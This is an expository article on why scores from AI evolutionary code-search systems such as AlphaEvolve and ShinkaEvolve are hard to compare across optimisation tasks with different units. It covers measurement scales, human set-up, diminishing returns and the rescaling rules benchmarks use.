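# Comparing AI systems on optimisation tasks whose scores have different scales

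## How open-ended optimisation tasks are scored

The goal of an open-ended optimisation task is to find the best solution possible, and each solution receives a numerical score. There is no pass mark, and often nobody knows the best possible score. Examples include packing circles into a square and making a program run faster. Since 2023 researchers have used tasks like these to compare AI systems that search for solutions by writing code. Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because their units differ. One task may return a sum of lengths and another a count of spheres, and there is no way to convert between them. Even within one task, a gain of a given size may be easy at the start and very hard near the record.

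### The search loop

Many of these systems use evolutionary code search, a loop in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and their scores influence which ones it sees again. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the version that Google DeepMind built. One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent, meaning an earlier program to improve on, and a few other programs as inspiration.
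2. A language model receives these programs with their scores and proposes a changed program.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and scores what comes out.
4. The system stores the program and its score, so that the program can become a parent later.

The evaluator is a fixed program written before the search starts. It checks a candidate solution and returns a raw score, which is a number in the task's own unit. In mathematics, the solution is usually an object such as a list of coordinates, and the evolving program is only a way to find it. For many of their problems, Novikov and colleagues gave each program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far.

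Several systems use this loop at different scales. FunSearch, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and drew millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files and needs only thousands of samples. OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma released in 2025, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve are open-source systems of the same type. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports a circle-packing run that needed 150 programs.

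The systems also differ in how they choose parents. One of ShinkaEvolve's rules sorts the stored programs by score and picks the program of rank $r$ with probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. With three programs and $\alpha = 1$, the best has a 6/11 chance of being picked, the next 3/11 and the last 2/11. Setting $\alpha = 0$ makes all programs equally likely, and with a very large $\alpha$ the best program is nearly always the parent. A search method consists of rules like these and rules for spending the money.

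A run is one independent execution of a search method on one task. Its budget is the limit on the programs, tokens, money or time it can use. The best score so far never gets worse during a run, and papers usually report its final value. Lange and colleagues saw this score rise quickly, then slowly, then level off in the 150-program run.

### Three of the nine problems

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares search methods on nine of the more than fifty problems in the AlphaEvolve paper. Its results table is small enough to work through by hand, and its scores are in very different units.

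The circle-packing task is to place 26 circles of any sizes inside a square with sides of length 1. The circles may touch but not overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii. A five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1 scores 2.5, and adding a small 26th circle in one of the gaps raises the score to 2.541. Checking a packing is simple. Agarwal (2026) counts 429 inequalities in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, with four per circle to keep it inside the square and one for each pair to rule out overlap.

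The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, six pennies fit around a seventh (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In three dimensions the answer is 12, though Newton and Gregory discussed in 1694 whether it might be 13. The task in the table is the same problem in eleven dimensions. The score is the number of spheres, so it can only change by whole numbers.

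Erdős's minimum overlap problem is the easiest of the four inequality-type problems to state without calculus. A solution splits the whole numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two groups of $n$, then subtracts every member of the second group from every member of the first. The score is the number of times the most common difference occurs, divided by $n$, for very large $n$, and lower is better. With the numbers 1 to 4, for example, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give no difference more than once.

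A candidate describes the split with a step function, which gives the share of each stretch of numbers that goes to the first group. An even mix everywhere scores 0.5, which was Erdős's bound in 1955. The page *Erdős minimum overlap constant*, part of a collection that Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao (2026) maintain as *Optimization Constants in Mathematics*, lists later bounds of 0.4 in 1956, 0.382002 in 1996 and 0.380927 in 2016. AlphaEvolve lowered the bound to 0.380924 in 2025.

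### The design and the results

AlphaEvolve's code is closed, so Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve as their example of an elaborate search method and compared it with two very simple ones. Independent sampling sends the language model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling works in generations of 20 programs. From the second generation on, the prompt also contains three programs drawn at random from those in the previous generation that ran without errors. After ten generations, the process restarts. Neither simple method uses scores to decide which programs the model sees.

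Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, which was enough for ShinkaEvolve to try 500 to 800 programs. The two simple methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve combined it with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite. The prompts contained as little domain knowledge as possible.

In the table, "constant" means a pure number that appears in an inequality. The last column gives a later value and its date.

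| Problem (unit of the score) | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (constant) | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.5028609 (May 2026) |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (constant) | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.9626 (May 2026) |
| Uncertainty inequality (constant) | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3482 (2026) |
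| Erdős minimum overlap (constant) | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.380868 (by June 2026) |
| Sums and differences of sets (exponent) | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.173077 (June 2025) |
| Largest against smallest distance, 16 points (squared ratio) | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.889230 (May 2026) |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (area) | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.03652989 (May 2026) |
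| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (count) | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 | 604 (September 2026) |
| Circle packing, 26 circles (length) | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.635983085 (August 2026) |

The AlphaEvolve column is for reference only. Its figures come from the 2025 paper, and the budget used to produce them is unknown but was probably much larger, and the set-up probably included more expert knowledge. The other three columns are comparable with each other. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems.

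ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because the experiments were expensive, and one run is weak evidence. When Gideoni and colleagues ran it three times on circle packing with a bare prompt, only one run reached the 2.63598 in the table, so another run might have put a lower score there.

OpenEvolve, run with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini for 300 generations per problem, failed to complete three of the nine problems. It scored 348 on the kissing number problem and 2.541 on circle packing. To three decimals, the circle packing score is the same as that of a plain grid with one extra circle.

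### Where the records stand

Most of the later values come from EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents post solutions and build on one another's work. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists the platform's best scores as of May 2026. By then, agents on the platform had improved both autocorrelation bounds and the distance ratio, but not the Heilbronn value. The paper credits another system, SimpleTES, with a still lower value for the Erdős problem, 0.380868.

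AlphaEvolve raised the record kissing number in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593, and it then rose to 604 on EinsteinArena. The record was still 604 on 25 September 2026, when *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) announced new bounds in nineteen other dimensions.

For sums and differences of sets, the task is to find sets of whole numbers that produce many more distinct differences than distinct sums, and the score is an exponent that expresses how many more. AlphaEvolve reached 1.1584 in May 2025 with a set of 54,265 integers. Later that month, Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, constructed a set with more than $10^{43546}$ elements and reached 1.173050. Zheng (2025) raised that to 1.173077 in June.

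A record is the best value found so far, and the true optimum may be well beyond it. For circle packing, Agarwal proved in August 2026 that no arrangement can exceed 2.7169, about 3 per cent above the best known packing. *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) gives a proved upper bound of 868 for the eleven-dimensional kissing number, which leaves far more room for improvement. For the Erdős problem, the proved limit is 0.379005, so the record can improve by less than 0.002.

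The evaluator can also limit the best score a method can reach. All four methods scored 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, where a candidate is a few coefficients that define a function. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the task to allow more coefficients, and all three methods they ran reached a better score, 0.3482, with the same $20 budget. That score is achievable under the wider formulation, but it may not be the world record.

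### What kind of numbers the scores are

Whether it makes sense to subtract or average scores depends on what information the numbers carry. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard classification of scales in his 1946 *Science* article "On the Theory of Scales of Measurement". He sorted scales by which changes to the numbers preserve that information.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values matters. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner led by a second or by ten minutes, and numbering the first three finishers 1, 5, 100 would give the same information as 1, 2, 3. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, and both are rises of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, because the zero point is a convention;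 in Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 50. Replacing every value $x$ with $ax + b$, where $a > 0$, preserves the information on an interval scale. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios also have meaning and only replacements of the form $ax$ are allowed. Four kilograms is twice as heavy as two kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

The sum of radii is a length, so it measures a packing on a ratio scale. It is a much weaker measure of the search method that produced the packing. A result of 2.63590 is better than one of 2.632, but the evaluator does not determine how much better the method must have been, so equal gains in score can represent different improvements in the method.

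An order-preserving rescaling changes the scores but keeps better solutions above worse ones. For example, cars that do 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon are evenly spaced on that scale. Over 100 miles, they burn 10, 5 and 3.3 gallons. If less fuel counts as better, the cars stay in the same order, but the gap between the first two is now three times the gap between the last two.

In circle packing, the choice of scale also changes which improvement looks larger. OpenEvolve scores 2.541, independent sampling 2.632 and sequential sampling 2.63590. In raw score, the first step, from OpenEvolve to independent sampling, is 0.091, and the second, from independent to sequential sampling, is 0.0039, more than twenty times smaller. Each packing can instead be scored as $-\log_{10}$ of its shortfall from the best known value, 2.635983085, so that cutting the shortfall tenfold adds one point. The three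 packings then score about 1.0, 2.4 and 4.1. Their order is unchanged, but the second step is now the larger one.

Only some parts of a search method depend on the scale of the scores. ShinkaEvolve's rank rule picks parents with the same probabilities after any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Lange and colleagues also describe a rule that weights a program by $\sigma(\lambda(F - m))$, where $F$ is its score, $m$ the median score, $\lambda$ a setting for how strongly scores matter, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. (A further factor favours programs that have had few offspring.) With $\lambda = 1$, a kissing configuration 36 spheres above the median gets a weight of almost exactly 1, and one 36 below gets almost 0. Two packings that lie 0.004 above and below their median get nearly equal weights, 0.501 and 0.499.

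## Why equal score gains can mean unequal gains in capability

If a system gains 0.01 on one task and 0.01 on another, one gain may be trivial and the other a world record. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A raw score measures the solution, often on a ratio scale.
2. Capability concerns how hard that solution was to find.
3. The relation between difficulty and score is curved, and the curve differs by task.
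4. So a score difference measures no fixed amount of capability.

Sprint times over 100 metres, for example, are on a ratio scale, so a one-second difference is the same amount of time anywhere on the scale. Many people could train to improve from 15 seconds to 14, but nobody has ever improved from 10 to 9.

### What the raw score measures

The claim that a raw score measures the solution holds well for circle packing, where the score is a total length. It holds less well when the designers of a task build a curve into the score. Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier-Eng*, present a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks. One is to write a controller for the workload, cooling and battery of a data centre. In each test scenario, the controller scores

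$$100\sqrt{0.85\,c + 0.15\,w}$$

minus penalties for dropped and overdue jobs, where $c$ and $w$ are the fractions by which it cuts carbon emissions and water use. Without penalties, a controller that cuts both by 1 per cent scores 10 points, a 4 per cent cut scores 20, and a 9 per cent cut scores 30. The first ten points take a cut of 1 percentage point, and going from 20 to 30 takes a further 5. The designers chose the square root to discourage controllers that chase large savings at the expense of service.

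The score that guides a search can also differ from the score reported in the results. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on the kissing problem. They fixed the number of spheres in advance and scored each arrangement by its total overlap, with zero as the goal. A search like this can reduce the overlap many times before the reported number of spheres rises by one.

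The conclusion holds even if equal score gains don't represent equal improvements in the solution, because they are then an even worse guide to capability.

### How much of the difficulty people remove beforehand

Defining capability by results alone would make a program that copies a published packing as capable as the system that discovered it. Comparisons of search methods usually try to rule this out by giving every method the same budget and information.

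A solution that is hard to find from one starting point can be easy to find from another, so the information a system is given matters a great deal. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and several hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in all three of Gideoni and colleagues' runs, compared with one of three with the bare prompt. The same hints lowered the scores of the two simple methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.63590 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. In an earlier version of the work, Gideoni and colleagues gave independent sampling a helper function that computes the largest possible radii for a given set of centres. With this function and 1,000 samples, it matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing.

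The uncertainty inequality is the clearest case of human set-up affecting a score. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. For each of them, we measure the distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. For functions that meet certain conditions, the product of the two distances can't fall below some constant, whose exact value is unknown. Any such function gives an upper bound on the constant, so a lower score is better.

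In 2017 Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger obtained a bound of 0.3523 from a bell curve multiplied by a polynomial with a few adjustable coefficients. The methods that tied at 0.3521 all searched over functions of the same form. The wider formulation, which brought ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods to 0.3482, allowed polynomials with more terms. Gideoni and colleagues also rescaled the building blocks so that the higher powers would not cause large numerical errors.

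Search had improved the bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation improved it by another 0.0039, about twenty times as much. But 0.3482 is not a record, since Georgiev and colleagues list an earlier published bound of 0.32831 and an announced but unpublished one of 0.3102. When they had AlphaEvolve choose the roots of polynomials from a different family, it reached 0.3216. AlphaEvolve has therefore scored both 0.3521 and 0.3216 on the same inequality, largely because people set up the search differently.

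Equal scores can mislead in the same way. If 0.3521 is about the best score that the original formulation allows, a tie at that score shows only that every method reached it. Gideoni and colleagues deliberately produced such a tie in Erdős's minimum overlap problem. When they limited candidates to step functions with ten steps, all three methods scored 0.3824. Without the limit, the methods had scored between 0.3810 and 0.3812.

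People can also supply the key idea behind a gain. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers such that every whole number from 1 to $n$ is the difference of two members. The score is the square of the set's size, divided by $n$, and lower is better. The best known score was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers every whole number up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat this score unaided, but it reached 2.6390 after Georgiev and colleagues gave it code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets.

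The amount of human work behind a score varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, describes subject experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it towards valid solutions. In both cases, the final score is normally listed in a results table as the system's.

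### What changes in the program when the score rises

Even with a fixed set-up, a score can rise for different reasons. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs. The runs cover four search methods (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX), five language models and 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from programming contests. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the dataset includes the full source code of every program.

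A language model labelled each edit with one or more of nine types:

- **Hyperparameter tuning** changes a constant, such as a step size.
- **Local refinement** makes a small improvement to existing logic.
- **Architectural change** replaces the overall approach.
- **Composition** combines existing pieces.
- **External dependency** brings in an outside library.
- **Efficiency** makes the code faster.
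- **Bug fix**, **pruning** and **refactor** repair, remove and reorganise code.

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more often associated with a higher score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for architectural changes as for other edits, 1.61 times for efficiency edits and 3.58 times for external dependencies. The last figure is the least reliable because it is based on only 104 edits, and external dependency was the one type on which the labelling model failed to match a human checker.

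Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of a program's score could come from tuning alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of various runs. For each one, a language model picked the constants worth adjusting, typically six, and a standard optimiser tried 24 settings of them without changing the rest of the code. The score improved for 22 programs, stayed the same for 8 and got worse for 6.

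For 15 programs from mathematical tasks, they also compared the tuned score with the best score the original run reached. Tuning matched or beat that score in 13 cases. In one run on a Heilbronn triangle problem, 100 iterations of evolutionary search had reached 0.521, and tuning a single intermediate program gave 0.886.

The test covered only fifteen programs. It shows that tuning could have replaced the later iterations, but those iterations may have reached their scores in some other way. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who infers capability from final scores, because a rise late in a run may look like a new idea when two dozen trials with an ordinary optimiser would have produced the same gain. Pelleriti and colleagues also point out that two search methods can behave identically and end with different scores because one happened to produce programs with more adjustable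 constants.

### The shape of the difficulty curve

Circle packing shows the curve in its simplest form. The five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1 scores 2.5, and the size of its gaps determines how much a 26th circle can add. The midpoint of a gap is $0.1\sqrt{2}$ from the centres of the four circles around it, which is half the diagonal of a square with side 0.2. The largest circle that fits in the gap has radius $0.1\sqrt{2} - 0.1$, so the total is

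$$2.5 + 0.1(\sqrt{2} - 1) = 2.5414.$$

Gideoni and colleagues report OpenEvolve's score of 2.541 but not the positions of its circles, so the score may come from this grid or from a different packing with nearly the same total.

Anyone can draw the grid without a search. Independent sampling covered 96 per cent of the distance from the grid's score to AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. The previous record, 2.634, lies in the remaining 4 per cent, and independent sampling did not reach it on a $20 budget.

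Other tasks show similar slowdowns. Chi and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on all 47 of their tasks, for 500 iterations each, and recorded every iteration at which the best score rose. A typical task had seven improvements. Most improvements came in the first 30 iterations, and across all tasks their frequency at iteration $t$ was roughly proportional to $1/t$. Later improvements were also smaller, with the typical size of the $k$-th roughly proportional to $1/k$. The researchers fixed the exponents at −1 before fitting, so another exponent might describe the data better.

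A frequency of $1/t$ means that a run will produce, on average, as many improvements between iterations 250 and 500 as between iterations 10 and 20. The later improvements are also smaller. Yet the language model and the search method are the same at iteration 500 as at iteration 10. If score gains measured capability, the system would seem to get much weaker during every run.

Chance alone would produce improvements about as often as Chi and colleagues observed. If every program were an independent draw from the same pool, each of the first $t$ programs would be equally likely to be the best of them, so the $t$-th would set a new best with probability $1/t$. Over 500 programs, that adds up to 6.8 improvements on average, close to the seven observed. Improvements can therefore become rare without any change in the system or any special barrier in the task, though this doesn't prove that OpenEvolve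 learned nothing from earlier programs.

Some of the slowdown may come from repeated work. In a typical EvoTrace run, about 30 per cent of added lines exactly copied lines deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues found that this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

Tasks follow different curves, and some have large gains late on, so giving more credit to late gains would not correct the scores for every task. In the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, the best known bound was 0.88922 and a quick experiment with AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a candidate in the direction that improves it fastest. After seeing this result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It also found gradient-based methods after a few hours, and it reached 0.961 after several more.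 AlphaEvolve's gain from the longer run, measured from 0.8962, was about nine times its gain from the quick experiment.

Human competitors' scores also show how the curve varies. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, awards bronze, silver and gold medals to the best entries. Gideoni and colleagues list the scores of the median competitor and the medallists in several competitions. In one from December 2021, the median was 0.953 and all three medals began at 0.956, to three decimals. In another, on detecting insults, the median was 0.778, bronze began at 0.791 and gold at 0.833. A gain of 0.003 over the median was enough for gold in the first competition but not enough for bronze in the second.

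The gap between two language models can also vary by task. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about fifteen times less per input token and thirty times less per output token. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, and many runs with it beat the best published bound for a few dollars in total. The ratio of calls tended to be larger on harder problems. On Nikodym sets, which are arrangements of points in finite geometries, the cheap model didn't find the most elaborate constructions.

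### Record gains side by side

Comparing new records side by side shows the differences between tasks most clearly. The table lists six of the improvements that Novikov and colleagues reported for AlphaEvolve in 2025.

| Problem (unit of the score) | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Gain | Gain as share of earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (count) | 592 | 593 | 1 | 0.17% |
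| Sums and differences of sets (exponent) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 0.01375 | 1.2% |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (constant) | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.00698 | 0.78% |
| Circle packing, 26 circles (length) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 0.00186 | 0.07% |
| Uncertainty inequality (constant) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.0002 | 0.06% |
| Erdős minimum overlap (constant) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.000003 | 0.0008% |

The raw score gain on the kissing number problem is more than 300,000 times the gain on the Erdős problem, but this ratio doesn't measure how much harder it was to achieve. Percentages remove the units, but they compare each gain with the old record, whose size has no particular connection with difficulty.

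Which gain is larger depends on the denominator. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) divides the kissing gain by the distance between the old record and the proved upper bound of 868, which gives 0.36 per cent. The same calculation for circle packing, with Agarwal's upper bound of 2.7169, gives 2.2 per cent. The circle-packing gain is therefore larger as a share of the distance to the upper bound, although the kissing gain is larger as a share of the old record.

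Davis, a computer scientist who says he is no expert on these problems, doubts the result's mathematical value, which a percentage can't measure. The two papers that had previously reached 592 did so by studying geometric symmetries and by extending a general optimisation method. He suspects that both are more interesting mathematically, and more likely to lead to further results, than a search that adds one sphere.

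Score gains can be hard to compare even when tasks share a unit. For matrix multiplication, the score is the number of multiplications an algorithm needs, and fewer is better. AlphaEvolve, from Novikov and colleagues, reduced it from 93 to 90 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix, and from 49 to 48 for two 4×4 matrices with complex entries. The smaller reduction is more famous because it improved on an algorithm of Strassen's that had stood for 56 years. Davis questions the practical value of the 48-multiplication algorithm because it uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. He estimates that multiplying two matrices of real numbers this way would take between 50 and 144 real multiplications, more than the 49 in Strassen's algorithm.

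A small gain can also take a lot of work when a field is mature. MAX-4-CUT is the task of dividing the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Researchers had shown that guaranteeing 0.9883 of the best possible result is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm to do it. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, lowered that figure to 0.987 using a 19-node structure that AlphaEvolve found. They argue that advances of this size in the field often need significant new techniques. They are describing their own result, but the point is plausible for any problem where experts have already made the easy improvements.

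Ratios of raw scores have the same weakness, even though ratios are meaningful for a length or a count. Pelleriti and colleagues reran the prompts behind 36 record-setting steps and report that the new programs typically recovered 76 per cent of the original score. In circle packing, 76 per cent of the record is about 2.0, far below the score of the grid that anyone can draw. In the eleven-dimensional kissing problem, 76 per cent of AlphaEvolve's 593 is about 451, more than ShinkaEvolve or either simple method achieved for $20.

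### The score as something a user pays for

One objection is that users care about results, not how hard they were to get. Chi and colleagues give the examples of a battery that charges ten minutes faster and a truss that needs 15 per cent less material. Davis, who is sceptical about the mathematical records, is impressed by AlphaEvolve's practical results at Google, which include saving 0.7 per cent of computing resources and cutting Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The size of such savings doesn't depend on how long the ideas took to find.

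The objection is correct within a single task that has a meaningful unit. Someone choosing between two schedules for the same data centre should compare the savings directly, however hard they were to find. Even then, equal gains may not be equally valuable. Cutting ten minutes from a battery's charging time may matter a lot to a driver if the battery can then charge within a lunch break, and cutting another ten may matter much less.

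The objection doesn't help across tasks without an exchange rate between their units. The two scores don't determine how many minutes of charging time equal a kilogram of steel, and most of the mathematical bounds have no buyer to set a price. Where prices exist, a user can convert every gain into money and add them up, which is a sensible way to measure what the results are worth to that user. The total can still rank the systems differently from their capability, because a weak system can earn a large sum from easy savings on a task where each unit is expensive.

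## Rescaling scores to a common range

Averaging, the simplest way to combine scores from several tasks, fails when one task's scale is much larger than the others', as in the nine-problem table from Gideoni and colleagues. If we reverse the sign of the four scores for which lower is better and add up all nine, sequential sampling beats ShinkaEvolve by 35.996 points. The kissing number problem alone gives sequential sampling a lead of 36, because it found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402. The other eight problems together reduce that lead by 0.004, so the average in effect compares only the kissing number results.

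Benchmark designers usually rescale each score to a common range before averaging. On a single task, rescaling never ranks a worse solution above a better one, though some rescalings give both the same score. The choice of rescaling matters much more in an average, because it determines how much a gain on one task counts relative to a gain on another. For example, it determines how many extra spheres on one task count as much as a gain of 0.01 in total radius on another.

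### Share of a reference score

One rescaling divides the raw score $a$ by a reference score $h$, often the best known one. For tasks where lower is better, it turns the fraction over:

$$\frac{a}{h} \ \text{(higher is better)}, \qquad \frac{h}{a} \ \text{(lower is better)}.$$

With AlphaEvolve's scores as the reference, sequential sampling averages 0.964 over the nine problems and ShinkaEvolve averages 0.955. Sequential sampling leads by about 0.008, and roughly four fifths of that lead still comes from the kissing number. Dividing by the reference scores removes the units, but the two methods' ratios differ most on the kissing number.

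Averaging these ratios treats a gain of 1 per cent of the reference as equally valuable on every task. In the kissing problem, 1 per cent is about six spheres, and the proved upper bound is more than 40 per cent above the current record. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the proved limit rules out a gain of half a per cent, so future progress on it will hardly affect an average of ratios.

*The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same ratio for 69 mathematical construction problems and doesn't cap it at 1. An overall score of 100 means a model matches the references on average. For 30 problems, the reference is a published record. For the other 39, it is the best construction Zhang's own algorithms produced, which may be weaker than published ones. One of these 39 problems is to find as many strings of 64 symbols as possible such that any three strings have a position where all three differ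 from one another. GPT-6 Astra found 177,147 strings, nine times the reference. That answer adds 13 points to its overall score, while matching a published record adds 1.4.

Problems with weaker references can determine which system ranks first. With code and web access, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 180 and GPT-6 Astra scored 143. Opus's whole lead came from the 39 problems without published records, which have the weaker references. On the 30 problems with published records, Astra was slightly ahead, with an average ratio of 0.998 against Opus's 0.985.

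### Position between a floor and a reference

A ratio measures progress from zero, but no serious packing scores zero. The grid with one extra circle scores 2.5414, which is 0.964 of AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. Independent sampling's packing scores 2.632, a ratio of 0.9985, so the two packings look almost equally good.

A second rescaling measures how far a score $s$ has moved from a floor $f$ towards a reference $r$:

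$$\frac{s-f}{r-f}.$$

If the grid is the floor, it scores 0 and independent sampling's packing scores about 0.96. The difference between them grows 28-fold, from 0.034 to 0.96, although neither packing has changed. The formula also works when lower scores are better. In the Erdős problem, with the even mix's 0.5 as the floor and AlphaEvolve's 0.3809 as the reference, sequential sampling's 0.3812 becomes 0.9975.

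The floor therefore sets a task's weight, because each unit of raw score adds more to the average when the floor is closer to the reference. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places 0 at a trivial baseline and 1 at the best attainable result. For an open problem, where that result is unknown, a record has to be used instead.

This rescaling also treats equal differences in raw score as equally valuable, and it keeps any nonlinearity that the designers built into the score. For example, the square-root rule in the data-centre task from *Frontier-Eng* gives 20 points for a 4 per cent cut and 30 for a 9 per cent cut. With a floor of 0 and the 9 per cent cut as the reference, the 4 per cent cut rescales to 0.67. It would rescale to 0.44 if the benchmark scored the percentage cut directly.

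Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, add limits at both ends. Their 30 tasks come from published machine-learning code, and the agent tries to improve an experiment by changing settings such as the learning rate. It sees the result of a baseline run and then makes five attempts, of which only the last counts. The floor $b$ is the baseline run's result, and the reference $a$ is a result reported by the original paper or code repository. The score is

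$$\min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{-1,\ \frac{s-b}{a-b}\right\}\right\}.$$

The limits are needed because some baselines are very close to the published result. Suppose the baseline reaches 90.0 per cent accuracy and the paper reports 90.2. An agent that drops to 89.2 would score −4 without the limits. Over 30 tasks, that one score would lower the agent's average by 0.13, compared with 0.03 when the limits are applied.

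Clipping gives all results beyond a limit the same score. An agent that beats the published result scores the same as one that matches it, which would be a serious defect in a benchmark about breaking records. A score of 1 may also be out of reach in the benchmark's reduced-budget setting, where each run uses about a tenth of the original training budget.

Even after clipping, a few tasks can decide a comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.175 over the 30 tasks and Kimi-2.6 averaged 0.110. Kimi scored −1 on both graph-learning tasks, where DeepSeek averaged 0.094. These two tasks account for more than the whole gap, and Kimi was slightly ahead on the other 28. Huai and colleagues also report the plain ratio to the published result, on which Kimi leads by 70.4 to 70.1 per cent.

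### Progress beyond the reference

Benchmarks that hope to see new records need a scale that continues past the reference. Alongside the ratio, Zhang reports a "gap closed", which measures progress from the reference $h$ towards a proven bound $B$. For tasks where higher is better, the formula is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\ln(a/h)}{\ln(B/h)}\right).$$

The logarithm gives equal credit for equal percentage gains. In one of the problems, the goal is to find a large set of points in which no three are evenly spaced, and the proven upper bound on the set's size is 11.6 times the best published size. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the record would close 28 per cent of the gap, and doubling it again would close another 28 per cent. On a linear scale, the first doubling would close 9 per cent and the second 19 per cent.

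The formula gives AlphaEvolve 0.44 per cent for the step from 592 to 593 spheres in the eleven-dimensional kissing problem and 2.3 per cent for the step from 2.634 to 2.63586 in circle packing. These figures depend on how tight the proven upper bounds are. If the true kissing number in eleven dimensions is far below the proven bound of 868, even a perfect solution will score well below 1. A tighter bound would raise the score of every configuration that beats the old record.

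The gap closed also can't be used to compare solutions below the reference, because they all score 0. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 average 0.000 on this measure, although their overall ratio-based scores are 7.6, 14.5 and 16.2. The best result without tools was GPT-6 Astra's 1.6 per cent.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, use a curve that levels off instead. BBO stands for black-box optimisation, in which a system can test candidates but can't see the formula behind their scores. The reference $r$ is the best value found by a standard statistical optimiser with the same starting data and the same number of tests. The floor $b$ is the best value in the starting data. On tasks with no known optimum, a value $y$ becomes

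$$q(y)=\begin{cases}0.6\,\dfrac{y-b}{r-b}, & b\le y\le r\\[2ex] 1-0.4\exp\!\left(-1.5\,\dfrac{y-r}{r-b}\right), & y>r.\end{cases}$$

A system that matches the optimiser scores 0.6. Improving on the optimiser by the same distance again raises the score to 0.91, and a third step of that length raises it to 0.98. The factor 1.5 gives the two pieces of the function the same slope where they meet. Better results always receive higher scores, but no score can reach 1, so an exceptional result on one task can't dominate the average.

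Three equal increases in raw score add 0.60, 0.31 and 0.07 to the rescaled score. On tasks where later gains are harder to find, those gains therefore receive less credit. The formula suits a benchmark designed to limit the influence of outliers, but it rewards breakthroughs poorly.

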